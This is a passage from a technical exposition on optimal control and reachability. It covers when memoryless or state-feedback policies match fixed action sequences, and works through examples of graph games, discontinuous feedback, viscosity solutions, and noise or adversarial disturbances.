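It also covers the first three tasks. In an avoid task, the opponent tries to lower the worst safety margin, which is a reach task with target margin −q. In a reach task, the opponent has an avoid task with safety margin −r. In reach-avoid, the opponent must keep the system out of the goal, at least until safety fails. An opponent who can do so forever can repeat a loop, and one who relies on a safety failure can remove the loops before it. Adding an opponent who takes turns with the controller, such as a gust of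 wind after each move, therefore creates no need for memory in any of these tasks on a finite graph.

The proof extends the deletion argument. When the controller gives up one group of edges at t, the opponent still needs a reply in case the controller uses them. Gimbert and Zielonka give the opponent one bit of memory, which records the group the controller used on the last visit to t, and the opponent plays the best strategy for the corresponding smaller graph. The same argument with the roles exchanged gives a second optimal pair, in which the opponent needs no memory. Combining the controller's strategy from the first pair with the opponent's strategy from the second gives an optimal pair in which neither player needs memory.

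### Memory of a fixed size

Bouyer and colleagues extend the theorem to policies with a fixed amount of memory. A *memory skeleton* has finitely many memory states, an initial one, and a rule that updates the memory after each label. The same skeleton must work in every graph, but the action chosen for each pair of graph state and memory state may differ between graphs. The two conditions become weaker because monotony now applies only to pasts that lead to the same memory state, and selectivity only to mixing loops that return the memory to its earlier state. The theorem and the corollary remain true with these changes. If the players need different skeletons in their one-player graphs, running both in parallel is enough for the two-player game.

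The worked example is the pass-or-fail version of reach-reach. Restoring monotony requires the memory to record whether the system has visited the first goal, and restoring selectivity requires it to record whether the system has visited any goal. These two bits have only three possible combinations: no goal yet, only the second goal, or the first goal with or without the second. No skeleton with fewer than three states works in every game.

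With graded margins, the skeleton must grow with the number of margins that can occur. Consider reach-always-avoid after pasts whose best target margins were 1, 2, …, n, with safety margins above n throughout. Suppose that, for some k, the system can either stay safe without visiting another goal, or visit a goal with target margin above n by passing through a state with safety margin k + ½. If the best target margin so far is k, visiting the goal is better, since k + ½ is more than k. If it is k + 1 or higher, not visiting the goal is better. Any two of these pasts therefore require different memory states, so a skeleton that works for all graphs needs at least n memory states.

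This is consistent with the one-bit policy of So and colleagues, which attains the best reach-always-avoid payoff from every start. Their rule for changing the bit uses the values of states in the particular graph, whereas a skeleton's updates depend only on labels. In his thesis, which Bouyer and colleagues discuss, Kopczyński calls memory *chromatic* if its updates depend only on labels and *chaotic* if they may depend on the edges themselves.

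Even if finite memory is enough for each player alone, it may not be enough when they play against each other, if the amount of memory can depend on the graph. In a counterexample by Bouyer and colleagues, each edge adds an integer to a running total, and the controller wins if the total grows to infinity or returns to zero infinitely often. Either player alone in a finite graph can play optimally with finite memory. In the two-player game, the opponent has a state where looping raises the total, and the controller has a state where looping lowers it. The controller can win by always bringing the total back to zero before returning to the opponent's state. But the opponent can loop more times than a controller with any fixed amount of memory can count, so the controller needs unlimited memory.

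### Infinite graphs

Some payoffs that can be maximized without memory in finite graphs require unlimited memory in infinite ones. Randour (2025), in the survey *Simplicity Lies in the Eye of the Beholder*, gives the long-run average as an example. Suppose a hub has, for every n, a loop of n steps that pays 0 on one step and 1 on each of the others. Repeating the n-th loop earns an average of 1 − 1/n, while taking the loops in order of length earns an average of 1 in the limit. A policy with finite memory uses only finitely many of the loops, so its average stays below 1. State-only policies can get arbitrarily close to 1, so V = v if both are suprema, but no state-only policy attains the value.

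Randour reports that chromatic finite memory suffices for a pass-or-fail task in all infinite graphs if and only if the task is *ω-regular*, meaning that a finite automaton can check it by reading the infinite label sequence. The pass-or-fail versions of all five tasks are ω-regular, because an automaton needs to store only which goals the system has visited and whether it has been unsafe.

These theorems apply only when both players can manage with little memory, but a designer usually cares only about the controller. Ohlmann (2023), in *Characterizing Positionality in Games of Infinite Duration over Infinite Graphs*, studies payoffs for which the controller needs no memory in any graph, however much the opponent needs. The policy must be optimal from every starting vertex. The main tool is a reference graph whose vertices are ordered by height so that every non-empty set of them has a lowest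 one. If an edge labelled c leads from v to v′, edges labelled c must also lead from every vertex above v to every vertex below v′. The worst payoff among paths from a vertex is therefore at least as bad as the worst payoff among paths from any lower vertex.

Ohlmann proves that the controller needs no memory if, for every size, there is a reference graph into which all smaller graphs fit. Fitting means that each vertex has an image, edges keep their labels, and the worst payoff from each vertex stays the same. The proof turns a strategy with memory into a state-only policy:

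1. Under the original strategy, the controller may visit the same state many times, with a different past and a different action each time. Give every such visit an image in the reference graph.
2. For each state, select the visit with the lowest image, and always take the action from that visit.
3. The next visit under the original strategy has an image at least as high as the lowest image for that next state. By the rule for edges, the reference graph therefore also contains the edge between the two lowest images.
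4. The new policy thus fits into the reference graph too, at the lowest height available for each state, so its worst payoff is at least as good as that of the original strategy.

For the pass-or-fail reach task without an opponent, the height can be the number of steps left before the goal. In each state, the policy then takes the action that the original strategy took on the visit with the fewest steps left. The quickest-path proof of Sharpless and colleagues is based on this idea.

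Ohlmann also proves the converse for payoffs that have a *neutral* label. Inserting such a label anywhere in a sequence leaves the payoff unchanged, and repeating it forever is as good as the best continuation. For the avoid payoff, a label with an unlimited safety margin is neutral. Ohlmann conjectures that the converse also holds for payoffs without a neutral label.

Ohlmann's definition requires a policy that attains the value, which excludes some cases where V and v are equal. In the earlier example, where the start has infinitely many actions, each better than the one before, both values are 1 but no policy attains 1. Avoid with arbitrary real margins therefore does not meet the definition. With finitely many possible margins, the greedy policy attains the value, even in an infinite graph.

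## Continuous states, continuous time and infinite horizons

A car's position and the angle of its wheels are real numbers, so it has infinitely many states and actions. On the avoid, reach and reach-avoid tasks, state-only policies can still come arbitrarily close to the best action sequence. However, a best action may no longer exist, and a system may be able to stay safe for any finite number of steps but not forever. A neural network's output also usually changes continuously with the state, and there may be no continuous policy that is safe from every starting state.

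### When no best action exists

With infinitely many actions, there may be no best one, because each may be slightly worse than another. The maxima in the definitions of v and V then become suprema, and we can only ask for a policy whose value is within a chosen ε > 0 of v.

In every deterministic system, V(s) = v(s) still holds for each start s on all three tasks. The avoid proof already covered infinite systems. For reach and reach-avoid, some sequence has a payoff within ε of v(s), and at some finite time T its score is within another ε of that payoff. The path up to T visits finitely many states, so we can cut out its loops as before. This leaves a state-only policy whose payoff is within 2ε of v(s).

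If the margins are bounded, a single state-only policy can also come within ε of v from every start. We round both margins down to multiples of ε, so they take only finitely many values. The state-only policy of So and colleagues, which attains the best payoff in the fewest steps, is then optimal for the rounded margins. Rounding changes each payoff by at most ε.

When costs add up over time, state-only policies can do much worse than fixed action sequences. Suppose a system has one state, and action n costs 2⁻ⁿ for n = 1, 2, 3, …. The sequence k+1, k+2, k+3, … costs 2⁻ᵏ in total, so the infimum of the total cost over all sequences is 0. A state-only policy repeats one action forever, so its total cost is infinite.

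In deterministic problems with nonnegative costs, sequences and policies do have the same optimal cost if policies may change with time. Bertsekas (1972), in *Infinite-Time Reachability of State-Space Regions by Using Feedback Control*, uses this wider class, in which a control law is a list of functions μ₀, μ₁, μ₂, …, one for each step. Let g(x, a) ≥ 0 be the cost of action a in state x, and let J(x) be the lowest total cost from x. Then

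J(x) = inf over a of { g(x, a) + J(f(x, a)) }.

At step k, the policy chooses an action that comes within ε/2ᵏ⁺¹ of this infimum. These errors add up to at most ε, so the policy's total cost is at most J(x₀) + ε from every start x₀. If every state has an action that attains the infimum, the policy can be greedy, always choosing such an action, and need not depend on k. Wherever J(x₀) is finite, the greedy policy's first k costs add up to J(x₀) − J(xₖ), which is at most J(x₀) because J is never negative.

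Bertsekas points out that staying in a region is a problem of this kind. The cost is zero if a run respects the constraints and infinite if it violates them. Because these are the only two possible values, some action always attains the infimum. This fits his result that, even in systems with disturbances, if a time-varying control law can keep the system in a region forever, a state-only policy can too.

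### Safe for any number of steps, but not forever

In the earlier fuse example, the controller chooses n and the system fails after n steps. Suppose the margin is 1 before the failure and −1 afterwards. Then v = V = −1 at the start, although the controller can keep the margin at 1 for any fixed number of steps by choosing a large enough n.

The usual computation therefore converges to the wrong table of values. After k updates, a fuse with n steps left has the value 1 if n > k and −1 otherwise. In the limit, the value is −1 for every burning fuse but still 1 for the start. This violates the Bellman equation, because every next state from the start has the value −1. One more update corrects it. If the system had to wait a number of steps of its choice before lighting the fuse, the correction would require a second infinite round of updates.

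The error comes from exchanging a supremum and an infimum, which can change the result. The avoid value is a supremum over sequences of an infimum over times, but the computation takes the supremum for each horizon first and then the infimum over horizons. For reach and reach-avoid, both operations are suprema, so their order does not matter and the values with a deadline always converge to v.

Bertsekas found the same problem in a system with one real-valued state and controls between −2 and 2. In one version of his example, the system can start at any state strictly between −1 and 1 and stay in the region for any number of steps chosen in advance, but it cannot stay there forever no matter where it starts.

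To see what prevents this, suppose we place a ball near the top of a hill, at a distance u from the top, where 0 < u ≤ 1. The distance doubles at each step, and the ball is safe as long as it is at most 1. With u = 2⁻ⁿ, the ball stays safe for n steps, so this is the fuse example in another form. Adding the single action u = 0 makes the start safe, because the ball can then stay at the top forever. This agrees with the computation.

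In Euclidean space, a set is *compact* if it is closed and bounded. The set of actions 0 < u ≤ 1 is not compact because it lacks its limit point 0. Bertsekas considers, for each n, the set of pairs (x, u) such that taking action u in state x allows the system to stay in the region for n steps. He proves that if these sets are nonempty and compact from some n on, the states that are safe for every finite n are exactly those that are safe forever. The proof for a deterministic system is short:

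1. Suppose that the system can stay in the region for any finite number of steps from x. For each n, choose an action uₙ that allows n steps.
2. By compactness, the actions uₙ have a limit point u for which (x, u) belongs to all the sets. This one action works for every n.
3. After taking it, the system is in a state from which it can again stay for any finite number of steps, so we can repeat the argument forever.

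The condition holds in finite systems. In Euclidean space, it holds if the region and the set of actions are compact, the next state depends continuously on the state and action, and the sets of pairs are not empty. If q is also continuous and the region where q ≥ v(s) is compact, applying the theorem to that region shows that a best sequence from s exists for the avoid task.

Compactness doesn't guarantee that v is continuous. On the hill, let the safety margin at distance x from the top be 1 − x, cut off at −1. After k updates, the value is 1 − 2ᵏx, with the same cutoff. Each of these functions is continuous, but their limit is 1 at the top and −1 everywhere else. *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints* (2026) considers this problem before fitting a neural network to an infinite-horizon function, because networks with the usual activation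 functions can represent only continuous functions. Its proof that the infinite-horizon function is continuous needs further assumptions.

### The cost of a continuous policy

Suppose a vehicle approaches an obstacle that covers the lateral positions from −1 to 1. The vehicle starts at a position y₀ between −2 and 2, moves sideways by at most 1 per step, and reaches the obstacle after two steps. It is safe if its final position y₂ is below −1 or above 1. From y₀ ≥ 0 it can move right by 1 twice and finish at 2 or beyond, and from y₀ < 0 it can move left by 1 twice and finish below −2, so every starting position has a safe action sequence.

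Let π be a continuous state-only policy. The positions are y₁ = y₀ + π(y₀) and y₂ = y₁ + π(y₁), so y₂ is a continuous function of y₀. From −2, the vehicle can get no further right than 0, so a safe policy must make it finish below −1. From 2, it must finish above 1. By the intermediate value theorem, y₂ = 0 for some start between −2 and 2, and the vehicle crashes from there. The same argument applies if the policy also depends on the step number, as long as it is continuous in y.

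A policy with one jump, which goes right if y ≥ 0 and left otherwise, is safe from every start. No continuous policy is safe from every start, but each single start has a continuous policy that is safe from it. "Always go right" is safe from every start above −1, and "always go left" from every start below 1. So continuous policies match action sequences when each start is considered separately.

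A steep continuous policy rarely crashes. If the vehicle moves by ky at each step, capped at a distance of 1 in either direction, it crashes when y₀ is within 1/(1 + k)² of the centre. If all starts are equally likely, it crashes from 1 start in 8 for k = 1, 1 in 242 for k = 10, and about 1 in 20,000 for k = 100.

Average performance can therefore look good while some starts remain unsafe. *Convergence of Neural Network Policies for Risk–Reward Optimization* (2026) proves that neural network policies can converge to an optimal policy with jumps if the system, when it follows that optimal policy, lands on a jump with probability zero. A random start is almost never exactly at y = 0, so average performance here also approaches the optimum as k grows. But for every k, a vehicle that starts at y = 0 drives straight into the obstacle.

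Zou, Lyu and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Bifurcation in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, study this effect in continuous time and call the required jump a *policy bifurcation*. In one of their theorems, the possible starts include a ring around an obstacle, and the goal region has no holes. A continuous policy moves this ring as an unbroken loop. If every start reached the goal safely, the loop would end inside the goal, where it could shrink to a point. The ring would then have contracted to a point without crossing the obstacle, which is impossible.

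If all starts are on one side of the obstacle, a continuous policy can sometimes be safe by always passing it on the same side. Another theorem by Zou and colleagues shows that such a policy can't match an optimal solution that uses both sides. In the abstract, they make the stronger claim that a safe policy must be discontinuous whenever the safe region has a hole of this kind, but their own illustration of a safe continuous policy contradicts this. In the two-step example, always passing on the same side is impossible only because the vehicle can't move far enough.

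Their experiments compared continuous policies with a policy that outputs several candidate actions and a weight for each. This policy takes the candidate with the highest weight, so its action can jump when the top candidate changes. In one simulated task, a car had to pass a stationary obstacle and return to its path. In the other, it had to pass in front of a crossing vehicle or give way. On ordinary evaluations, the better of the two continuous methods earned about as much as the multi-candidate policy and seemed to satisfy the constraints.

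The two policies differed when the car started near the centre line. Zou and colleagues started it 0.01 metres to the left of the line, on it, and 0.01 metres to the right. The new policy switched abruptly between passing on the left and on the right, while the continuous one steered nearly straight ahead and violated the constraint. They also tested a mobile robot moving at 0.3 metres per second towards a square obstacle. The continuous policy avoided the obstacle when the robot started to either side, but hit it from a central start. The new policy avoided it from the central start too. These tests show the predicted failure in learned policies, but they do not show that every continuous policy would fail on the same tasks, because the starts do not surround the obstacle.

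Random actions can replace the jump. *Diffusion Policy through Conditional Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) describes a test with goals placed symmetrically around an agent. A policy that drew actions from a single bell curve averaged the opposite directions and hardly moved, but a policy whose distribution had several peaks moved towards one of the goals.

The vehicle can use the same idea. It always moves by 1, and its probability of going right rises continuously from 0 at y = −½ to 1 at y = ½. From any start in between, the first step leaves it at least ½ from the centre, and the second takes it further in the same direction. The vehicle is therefore safe from every start, even though its action probabilities change continuously with y.

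### Feedback in continuous time

In continuous time, f gives the velocity of the state instead of the next state, and a function of time u(t) replaces the action sequence. As Grüne explains, the equation ẋ = f(x, u(t)) has a unique solution, at least for some time, if f is Lipschitz in x and u is measurable and locally bounded. A function is Lipschitz if the change in its output is at most a constant times the change in its input. The control function u can have any number of jumps.

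A feedback rule k with jumps is more difficult, because ẋ = f(x, k(x)) may have no solution. Sontag's *Stability and Stabilization* gives the example of a point on a line that moves left at speed 1 when x ≥ 0 and right at speed 1 when x < 0. No ordinary trajectory starting at 0 obeys this rule, because the point must move left at x = 0 but must move right as soon as x < 0.

Requiring k to be continuous avoids this, but may make the task impossible. Sontag discusses the task of bringing a system to rest at the origin. A system is *asymptotically controllable* if from each start some control function brings it to the origin without large detours or unbounded controls near the origin. A *stabilizing* feedback does this from every start. Asking whether every asymptotically controllable system has a stabilizing feedback is another way of asking whether policies can do what control functions can.

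The standard counterexample for continuous feedback is a shopping cart. It can drive forwards and backwards at speed u₁ and turn at rate u₂, but it can't slide sideways. If θ is its orientation, its two position coordinates and its orientation change at the rates

(u₁ cos θ, u₁ sin θ, u₂).

The cart can get to any position by turning and driving, but Brockett's theorem shows that no continuous state-only feedback stabilizes it. Such a feedback can exist only if states and controls near zero can produce every sufficiently small velocity vector. Near θ = 0, the cart can't produce (0, ε, 0) with ε ≠ 0, because a first coordinate of 0 forces u₁ to be 0, which makes the second coordinate 0 as well.

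The proof uses an energy-like function that decreases along every trajectory of a stabilized system. On the boundary of a region where this energy is low, all velocities F(x) = f(x, k(x)) point inwards, and they still do after we subtract a small constant vector p. A fixed-point theorem then gives a state inside the region where F(x) − p = 0, so the velocity there is p.

Sontag's second example is closer to the vehicle and the obstacle. In this system, every motion follows either the horizontal axis or a circle through the origin, and u determines the direction and speed. For the system to approach the origin, u must be negative at (1, 0) and positive at (−1, 0). Along any path between these points that avoids the origin, a continuous feedback must be zero somewhere, and the system stops there. This system satisfies Brockett's necessary condition, so the condition is not sufficient.

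In *Asymptotic controllability implies feedback stabilization*, Clarke, Ledyaev and colleagues (1997) proved that every asymptotically controllable system has a stabilizing feedback if the feedback is allowed to be discontinuous. They also had to define how such a feedback acts on the system. In their definition, the controller measures the state at times t₀ < t₁ < t₂ < …, computes k(x(tᵢ)), and holds this control constant until the next measurement. The feedback is stabilizing if, for any bounded set of starting states and any small neighbourhood of the origin, every schedule with sufficiently frequent measurements brings the system into that neighbourhood and keeps it there, without large excursions along the way.

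With measurements every 0.01 seconds, the point in Sontag's example moves 0.01 to the left of 0, returns, and repeats. As the interval shrinks, its trajectory approaches the one that stays at 0. Filippov's definition of a solution, also common, replaces the velocity at a jump with a set of averages of nearby velocities. Sontag reports that this doesn't help with the cart, because a feedback that stabilizes a system in Filippov's sense can exist only if Brockett's condition holds.

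The construction by Clarke and colleagues resembles a greedy policy. It starts from a function that measures the remaining cost of reaching the origin, smooths it slightly, and chooses a control that makes the smoothed function fall as fast as possible. *Global Stabilization for Systems Evolving on Manifolds* extends the result to curved state spaces, such as one where the cart's orientation is an angle.

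Letting the feedback depend on time as well as state can sometimes remove the need for a jump. Sontag cites a result by Coron that gives continuous feedback laws k(t, x) for controllable systems that stand still when the control is zero, as the cart does. In discrete time, any function from states to actions defines a trajectory, so even discontinuous feedback has a well-defined solution. Hanba (2015), in *Controllability to the origin implies state-feedback stabilizability for discrete-time nonlinear systems*, shows that state feedback can bring a discrete-time nonlinear system to the origin in finitely many steps if the system is asymptotically controllable and satisfies a rank condition at the origin.

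For the avoid task, we can use the discrete-time proof directly by treating each second of control as one action. The controller measures the state once a second and runs a planned control function until the next measurement. If q is bounded, the earlier rounding argument gives one rule that comes within ε of v from every start. This rule follows fixed plans between measurements, so it is not a feedback rule in the strictest sense.

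### Viscosity solutions

In continuous time, the Bellman equation becomes a partial differential equation. For the avoid task with a fixed end time T, the value v(x, t) satisfies

min{ q(x) − v, ∂v/∂t + max over u of ∇v · f(x, u) } = 0,

with v(x, T) = q(x), wherever v is differentiable. The equation requires v never to exceed the current margin. Where v is below that margin, it must stay constant along an optimal trajectory.

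Values often have kinks, where the derivatives don't exist. Suppose the vehicle from before moves sideways at any speed up to 1, and its payoff is |y| − 1 at time T. It should move away from the centre, so the value is |y| + (T − t) − 1, which has a kink at y = 0. For a payoff that depends only on the final state, the equation has no q term, and here it becomes

∂v/∂t + |∂v/∂y| = 0.

A function can satisfy the equation everywhere except at its kinks and still not be the correct value function. For example, if the payoff is 0 wherever the vehicle finishes, the value is 0 everywhere. The tent-shaped function w = max{ 0, T − t − |y| } is also 0 at time T and satisfies the equation wherever it has derivatives, but it is positive near the centre before time T.

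A *viscosity solution* is a function that passes an additional test at every point, including kinks. Any smooth function φ that touches it from above must make the left-hand side of the equation at least 0, and any that touches it from below must make the left-hand side at most 0. At the ridge of the tent, φ = T − t touches w from above. Its time derivative is −1 and its slope in y is 0, so the left-hand side is −1 and w fails the test. The true value |y| + (T − t) − 1 passes. No smooth function can touch its V-shaped kink from above, and any that touches it from below has time derivative −1 and a slope between −1 and 1, so the left-hand side is at most 0.

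Hirsch and colleagues prove that for finite-horizon avoid, reach and reach-avoid tasks, the value is the only continuous viscosity solution with the correct values at the end time. This identifies the best result over control functions, but doesn't by itself provide a feedback law. In the vehicle example, the slope of v gives the optimal direction, which is right when y > 0 and left when y < 0. At the kink, both directions are optimal and the feedback jumps, so the feedback needs a definition such as the one by Clarke and colleagues.

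With an infinite horizon, the time derivative disappears from the avoid equation, and the equation again has more than one solution. Any constant that is at most the smallest value of q is a smooth solution, because its gradient is zero. These constants correspond to the table with −100 in every state, which solved the discrete Bellman equation.

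## Noise, opponents and hidden states: when feedback does better

In a deterministic system with a known start, no policy beats the best action sequence, because we can record a policy's actions and replay them. This argument fails when there is noise, because the same policy takes different actions on different runs, and a sequence recorded on one run may be wrong for the next.

### A cart in gusty wind

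Suppose a cart on a line moves from position x to x′ = x + u + w at each step, where the action u lies between −1 and 1 and w is a gust of wind. Each gust is −1 or 1 with equal chance, independently of the others. The cart starts at 0 and is safe while |x| is at most 1.

The policy u = −x cancels the current position, so the next position is just w and the cart is always safe. If the first gust is 1, this policy produces the list "0, −1". Replaying that list when the first gust is −1 pushes the cart from −1 to −2, and a second gust of −1 takes it to −3.

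The best list for two steps stays safe with probability 3/4. If u₀ is not 0, one of the two gusts pushes the cart out immediately, so the probability is at most 1/2. If u₀ = 0, the cart is at −1 or 1 after the first gust. After the second, it is at u₁ − 2, u₁ or u₁ + 2, with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. The safe region has width 2, so it contains at most two of these positions. With u₁ = 1, the positions are −1, 1 and 3, and the first two are safe.

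Longer fixed action sequences are less likely to stay safe. The best one, "0, 1, −1, 1, −1, …", stays safe for three steps with probability 62.5% and for ten steps with probability about 14%.

Now let w take any value from −1 to 1, and ask for a guarantee instead of a probability. The policy u = −x still keeps the cart safe forever. No list guarantees even two safe steps. After one step, the possible positions fill an interval of width 2, and after two steps an interval of width 4. An action in a fixed list shifts the whole interval but can't make it narrower, whereas a measurement reduces it to a single point. (A cart that measured its position only at every second step could guarantee no better than |x| ≤ 2, which is relevant to robots that execute several actions at a time.)

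Noise does not always give feedback an advantage. If the payoff were the cart's average final position, the list "1, 1" would do as well as any policy, because the gusts average to zero whatever the controller does.

### Who chooses first

Suppose an opponent chooses the gusts to do as much harm as possible. We can compare three controllers by the order in which the two sides choose:

- A fixed list comes first, and the opponent chooses all gusts after seeing it.
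- A policy alternates with the opponent. The controller chooses u₀, the opponent w₀, the controller u₁, and so on.
- An informed controller learns all the gusts in advance and then chooses its list.

Their best guaranteed payoffs always satisfy

fixed list ≤ policy ≤ informed controller.

The first inequality holds because a policy with a clock can ignore the state and carry out the list. The second follows from the recording argument. Once the gusts are known, a policy produces a single list, which the informed controller can also choose. So v ≥ V still holds, but only if v is the value for a controller that knows the gusts in advance. With random gusts, both arguments work with averages instead of worst cases.

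Both inequalities are strict for the cart. The table shows how far from 0 the opponent can drive it within two steps.

| Controller | Best choice | Greatest distance | Safe if the limit is 1 | Safe if the limit is ½ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed list | 0, 0 | 2 | no | no |
| Policy | u = −x | 1 | yes | no |
| Informed controller | u = −w | 0 | yes | yes |

The policies in this comparison may depend on time as well as state. For avoid, reach and reach-avoid tasks on finite graphs, it also holds for state-only policies, because the controller needs no memory against an opponent who takes turns.

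For the avoid task, the policy value satisfies

V(s) = min{ q(s), max over u of min over w of V(f(s, u, w)) },

and methods that certify controllers under disturbance check inequalities of this form. No such equation in s exists for the fixed list, because its next action must suit every state the system might now be in.

### Strategies that cannot look ahead

The usual definition of the policy value in Hamilton-Jacobi reachability seems to involve no policy. In *Exact Decomposition of Adversarial Dual-Objective Value Functions* (July 2026), for example, the opponent chooses a strategy σ, which turns each control signal into a disturbance signal. The controller then chooses a control signal, knowing σ. The strategy must be *nonanticipative*, meaning that if two control signals agree up to some time, the opponent's replies to them also agree up to that time.

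In discrete time with finitely many steps, states and actions, this definition gives the policy value:

1. Take any nonanticipative σ and run the best policy against it. Since σ determines every gust, the run produces a single list, and this list earns at least the policy value against σ.
2. The opponent can choose the σ that always replies with the most harmful gust in the current state. Against this σ, no list earns more than the policy value.

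Letting σ depend on the whole control signal, including its future, would give the value of a fixed list, while making σ ignore the control signal would give the value for an informed controller.

A nonanticipative opponent can still react to the controller's current action, which can decide the outcome. For example, if x′ = x + uw, and u and w are each −1 or 1, whoever chooses second determines the direction of motion.

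The July paper uses this definition to prove that the earlier formulas for reach-always-avoid and reach-reach, which replace the target margin with r′, remain exact against an opponent. The result holds in continuous time with a finite horizon, as long as we also compute every value in the formulas against the opponent.

This needed a new proof because the earlier argument fixed the time of the visit in advance, which a controller can't do if the wind affects when the cart arrives. Another formula, which computes the reach-reach value by choosing the better of the two orders at the start, is correct without an opponent but fails with one. Suppose the wind carries the cart either to goal 1 and then goal 2, or to goal 2 and then goal 1, and the controller has no influence. The cart always visits both goals, but whichever order the controller chooses at the start, the wind can carry the cart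 in the other. The paper gives a version of this example in which a disturbance moves a point along a line.

A follow-up from August 2026, *Exact Decomposition of Value Functions for Two-Player Games in Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, covers tasks with a first goal and a general second stage. It replaces the target margin for the first goal with the smaller of that margin and the value of the second stage. When there is an opponent, its theorem requires that starting the second stage later never makes the whole task easier.

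Otherwise, the formula can return failure even when every run succeeds. In a small example, places A and C both count as the first goal, E is the second goal, and P is a puddle that the cart must avoid during the second stage. From A, the wind carries the cart either straight to E, or through P and C to E. Both runs succeed, because we can count A as the first goal in the first run and C in the second. But the second stage has a negative value at A, because the wind can still send the cart through P, so the formula does not count A. If the wind then carries the cart straight to E, the cart never visits C, and the formula returns failure. The formula determines before the wind acts whether the visit to A counts, while the payoff is computed from the completed run.

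The July paper applies its results to drug dosing. In one model, the blood's total exposure to a drug must reach a therapeutic level while the concentration in the kidneys stays below a toxic level. The disturbances represent uncertainty about how fast the drug moves from the blood to the kidneys and leaves the body. Reach-always-avoid suits this task better than reach-avoid because drug already in the blood still passes into the kidneys after the treatment has reached its target.

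### When the start is hidden

A deterministic system can still need feedback if the controller doesn't know its initial state. An unknown initial state has the same effect as a single unknown disturbance before the first step.

The vehicle that had two steps to get past an obstacle is an example. For every start between −2 and 2, there is a safe list of actions. But any single list shifts every start by the same total amount D, so a vehicle that starts at −D ends at 0, in the middle of the obstacle. Only a policy, such as the earlier one with a jump at the centre, can be safe from every start.

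Sometimes one list of actions works from every start. In the corridor with a goal at each end, "left, left, right, right" visits both goals from all three cells, because the walls stop the cart. A controller can carry out this list without sensors, whereas a state-only policy with perfect sensors fails from the middle cell.

If sensors show only part of the state, a policy may need memory even to reach one goal. Suppose a robot starts in a red or a blue room, and each room leads to its own junction. The two junctions look the same, but the goal is to the left after the red room and to the right after the blue one. No fixed action sequence works from both rooms, and neither does a rule based only on the current sensor reading. A policy that remembers the room's colour reaches the goal every time.

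*Approximation of risk-averse optimal feedback control* (2025) compares an approximate feedback law, computed in advance, with the optimal open-loop control for linear systems with uncertain dynamics. The feedback law matches the optimal control along the optimal trajectory. In 10,000 simulated runs for each of several initial conditions, it was much more robust to changes in the initial condition.

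### "Open-loop" controls that react to noise

In stochastic control, "open-loop" often describes controls that can react to what happens, unlike a fixed action sequence. Yong and Zhang (2021), in *Non-equivalence of stochastic optimal control problems with open and closed loop controls*, call a control open-loop if it depends on the noise so far, and closed-loop if it depends on the path of the state so far.

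In discrete time, observing the noise is at least as good as observing the state, because a controller can calculate the current state from the initial state, its own actions and all past noise. In the cart example, it can choose u₁ = −w₀, which is the same action as −x₁.

In continuous-time problems, both kinds of control usually have the same value. Yong and Zhang explain that under suitable regularity conditions both values solve the same partial differential equation, which has only one continuous viscosity solution. *Asymptotic Perron's method and simple Markov Strategies in stochastic games and control* (2014) also shows that, under its assumptions, open-loop controls in problems with one controller have the same value as simple policies that choose a new action only at certain times, based on the state at those times.

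Yong and Zhang then construct a problem in which the open-loop value is 0 and the closed-loop value is 1. The state is X = (accumulated drift) + B, where B is Brownian motion, the continuous-time version of a random walk. The controller chooses a drift between 0 and 1. They divide the time after 0 into infinitely many intervals that become shorter and shorter toward 0, so there is no first interval. The payoff is 1 if, at almost all times, the drift equals the fractional part of the average speed of X over the interval before the current one, and 0 otherwise.

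A controller that sees X can read off the average speed and obey the rule, so it earns 1. A controller that sees only B has to calculate X from B and its own past drift. But the drift in each interval depends on the interval before it, and there is no first interval. Tsirelson had proved that no process calculated from B alone obeys this rule. Yong and Zhang show that the probability of obeying it near time 0 must be either 0 or 1 for any open-loop control. If it were 1, they could extend the control to a process that Tsirelson ruled out, so the probability and the payoff are both 0.

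This result shows that even a controller with perfect information about the noise can do worse than one that observes the state. It doesn't compare fixed lists with policies, but the cart already shows that noise can favour a policy. The example relies on a payoff that depends on the whole paths of X and B and changes abruptly with them. Yong and Zhang also prove that closed-loop controls cannot do better if the noise coefficient does not depend on the control and the problem meets certain continuity and boundedness conditions. They leave open whether a gap can occur when the dynamics and payoff depend only on the current state.

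"Open-loop" has another meaning in models of large populations. In *Mean-field Markov decision processes with common noise and open-loop controls* (2019), the open-loop value depends on the information available at the start. Suppose identical agents all start in the same place and must spread out evenly over two sites. If they share a feedback rule that assigns one action to each state, they all go to the same site, but if each agent starts with a private random number, half of them can go to each. The paper shows that with rich enough initial information, the open-loop problem has the same Bellman equation as the problem with randomised feedback.

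### Replanning under small noise

*Model predictive control* is a common compromise that plans with fixed lists of actions but keeps measuring the state. The controller computes the best list from its current state, carries out only the first action, then measures again and computes a new list. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes this as embedding feedback in open-loop optimisation. This method avoids computing a policy for all states, which is often intractable.

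Suppose the planner ignores the noise and plans to the end of the task each time. Without noise, it does exactly as well as the best list. With small noise of size σ, two papers show that its expected cost exceeds that of the best policy by at most a constant times σ⁴. Doubling a small noise level therefore makes this bound 16 times larger.

A one-step example shows where the fourth power comes from. Let the final position be u + σw, where w is −1 or 1 with equal chance, and let the cost of ending at x be eˣ − x. Without noise, the best action is u = 0. With noise, the average cost is eᵘ cosh σ − u, and the best action is −ln cosh σ, or about −σ²/2. The best action shifts only by order σ² because the two values of w are equally likely, so effects proportional to σ cancel. The average cost is flat at its minimum, so an action that is wrong by δ raises it by only about δ²/2. Ignoring the noise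 therefore raises the average cost by about σ⁴/8, which is 0.000012 for σ = 0.1 and 0.0002 for σ = 0.2.

Carrying out the original list without replanning loses much more. For the cart, with gusts −σ or σ and cost x₁² + x₂², the list "0, 0" has an average cost of σ² + 2σ² = 3σ². Replanning gives u₁ = −x₁ and the lowest possible average cost, 2σ². In linear systems with quadratic costs and independent noise, a controller can plan as if there were no noise and still act optimally, provided it recomputes the action from the measured state.

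Messerer, Baumgärtner and colleagues (2024), in *Fourth-order suboptimality of nominal model predictive control in the presence of uncertainty*, prove the bound for a finite horizon under these assumptions:

- The dynamics and costs are smooth, and there are no constraints.
- The noise at each step is independent of the rest, has zero mean and is bounded.
- At every step, there is a unique best action, at which the cost curves upward.
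- The planner finds the global optimum and shortens its horizon by one after each step.

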